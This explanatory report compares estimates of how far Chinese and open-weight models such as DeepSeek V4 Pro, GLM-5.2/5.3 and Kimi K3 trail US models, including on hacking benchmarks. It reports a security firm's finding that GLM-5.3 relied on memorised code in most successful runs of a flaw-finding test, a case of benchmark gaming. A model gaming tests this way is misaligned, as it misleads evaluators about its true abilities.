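DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, which is longer than its benchmark results alone would suggest. It placed its model between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were a little over four months old and about two months old, so the comparison would give a lag of two to four months.

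### GLM-5.2

CAISI names the American models that most closely match Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but doesn't calculate the gap in months. GLM-5.2 came out about six months after GPT-5.2, its closest match overall, and about four months after Opus 4.6, its closest match in hacking.

Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks earlier, so the claim implies a lag shorter than that. CAISI's PortBench result suggests a lag of more than four months, but PortBench tests only one kind of programming, and Z.ai was describing results on standard coding benchmarks.

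The four-month lag in hacking meant a large difference in scores because the leading models were improving so fast. On ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI gives GLM-5.2 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only ten weeks earlier.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reaches similar figures with its own tests. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these two results.

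The headline fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's internal tests, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also cautions against using the result to predict whether open models will soon repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

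### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, looked much closer to the frontier. It came first on Arena's web development board, where people vote on web pages that models have built, and third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated its lag on that index and on the ECI, using both methods:

| Index | First American model at least as good | Closest American model below it | Lag from those two models | Lag from trend lines |
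|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

On these figures, changing the index changes the gap by more than three months, and changing the method adds about one or two. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness. The ECI score is scaling01's own preliminary calculation, based partly on results that Moonshot published. Its 90% interval is about 4.3 points wide, or around three and a half months at 15 points a year, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is much less precise than it looks.

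In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. These results could support an even stronger claim, but 24 of the benchmarks test vision or agent work, and none tests hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI tested models' hacking ability in the joint evaluation that NIST published a week after the announcement. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

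Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models in earlier tests finished it in six and seven. With so few runs, the difference between one success and six narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance, though the ExploitBench scores also suggest a gap.

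The institutes did not convert these results into months. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall hacking score for it comes from ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's own tests, they switched off the separate safeguards on the American models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training on Claude's answers would provide few examples of that work. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot focused on coding and agents.

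By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A model's lag at release doesn't change afterwards, but its country's lag grows by a day every day until one of the country's developers releases a better model. Estimates of China's lag therefore tend to be shorter just after a big Chinese release than just before the next one.

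### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several groups have since tested how well it can hack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on their own. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives Anthropic's ExploitBench counts, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so on this measure GLM-5.3 matched a model announced four months before it.

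Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines several benchmarks, gives a longer lag than Anthropic's counts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's counts, which come from ExploitBench alone.

A third test raises the problem of leaked answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

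Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, but Help Net Security doesn't report how often. It's therefore unclear whether memorised code makes GLM-5.3's lag look shorter than it is.

### Lags that answer different questions

The table puts the main estimates side by side. Where a source gives only the matching models, the months come from their release dates.

| Who | Models compared | Domain | Method | Result |
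|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Five domains | Matching model and trend lines | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Standard reasoning benchmarks | Models just above and below | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Overall | Matching model | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Hacking | Matching model | About 4 months |
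| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 and Claude models | Coding | Models just above and below | Under 3 weeks |
| UK AISI | Leading open and closed models | Hacking | Matching model | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Artificial Analysis index | Both methods | 1.2–2.9 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | ECI | Both methods | 4.4–6.1 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and leading US models | Hacking | Scores on the same test | 32.2% against 76.2%, no months given |
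| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | Level of the closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | ECI | Average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | ECI | Average | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |

The last two rows use the same index but compare different groups. "Open" and "Chinese" are easy to confuse because most of the best open-weight models now come from China, but Chinese companies also make closed models and American companies also release open ones. The periods also differ, since the seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes years when Chinese developers were much further behind.

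Estimates for one domain can also look like a trend when they are listed with general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, both from the general index. It then lists seven months in September, from a test of understanding photos of IKEA furniture being assembled, and six to seven in October, from hacking benchmarks. Because the later estimates come from different tests, the increase doesn't by itself show that open models fell further behind during the year.

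People also disagree about whether to count unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from that date would raise GLM-5.3's lag on ExploitBench from about four months to five and a half. Chinese developers presumably also use their models internally before release, so a fair comparison would need internal dates for both countries, which hardly anyone outside the companies has.

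### Percentages and Chinese estimates

A much smaller figure circulated widely in October 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure came from LiveBench, a single benchmark suite, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

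Converting a percentage like this into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. The percentage also depends on the scale. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, which is a gap of 28% by the same arithmetic. New American releases and a change in the index's tests explain some of the difference from LiveBench, but neither percentage measures how far behind China is in time. Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and measures against distillation.

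Chinese experts tend to describe a smaller gap than American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives no method for this estimate. The two-to-three-month figure is close to what scaling01 gets for Kimi K3 from trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index, and well below most of the ECI figures.

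Yu Xiaohui, a former head of CAICT, considers Chinese models broadly comparable to foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. This resembles CAISI's results for V4 Pro. Yu has no obvious reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses, so his view is useful support for that part of CAISI's findings.

### The dispute over CAISI

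The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects to CAISI's report on V4 Pro because CAISI probably has a political agenda and because its chart shows the gap between the countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

There is good reason to suspect that CAISI has a political interest in the result. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI may therefore find it easier to publish a long lag than a short one.

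CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't have picked tests because the model failed them. It could still have favoured tests that Chinese models were likely to do badly on, and it built both PortBench and the hacking benchmark itself. But V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent non-profit.

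CAISI has also published results that don't help promote American models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind in hacking. UK AISI, which works closely with CAISI but has its own tests, reached the same estimate for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks. Some political interests also favour a short lag. Anthropic wants people to worry about powerful open-weight models, so it has reason to stress how close GLM-5.3 is.

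The disagreement over whether the gap is widening may come partly from the scales. CAISI's scale measures odds, while the Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of scores. Suppose the leading American and Chinese models score 60% and 50% one year and 90% and 80% the next. The gap between their average scores stays at ten points. But the American model's odds of success rise from 1.5 times the Chinese model's to 2.25 times, which doubles the gap on CAISI's scale from about 70 points to 141. This effect is small near the middle of the range, though, where most scores on the Artificial Analysis index are.

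The choice of tests probably matters more. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards office work and coding, and its recent versions include neither hacking challenges nor abstract puzzles, two of the areas where V4 Pro did worst. CAISI could show how much of the disagreement this explains by publishing its trend lines with each domain left out in turn. It has promised a fuller account of its method, but its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include this breakdown or a margin of error in months.
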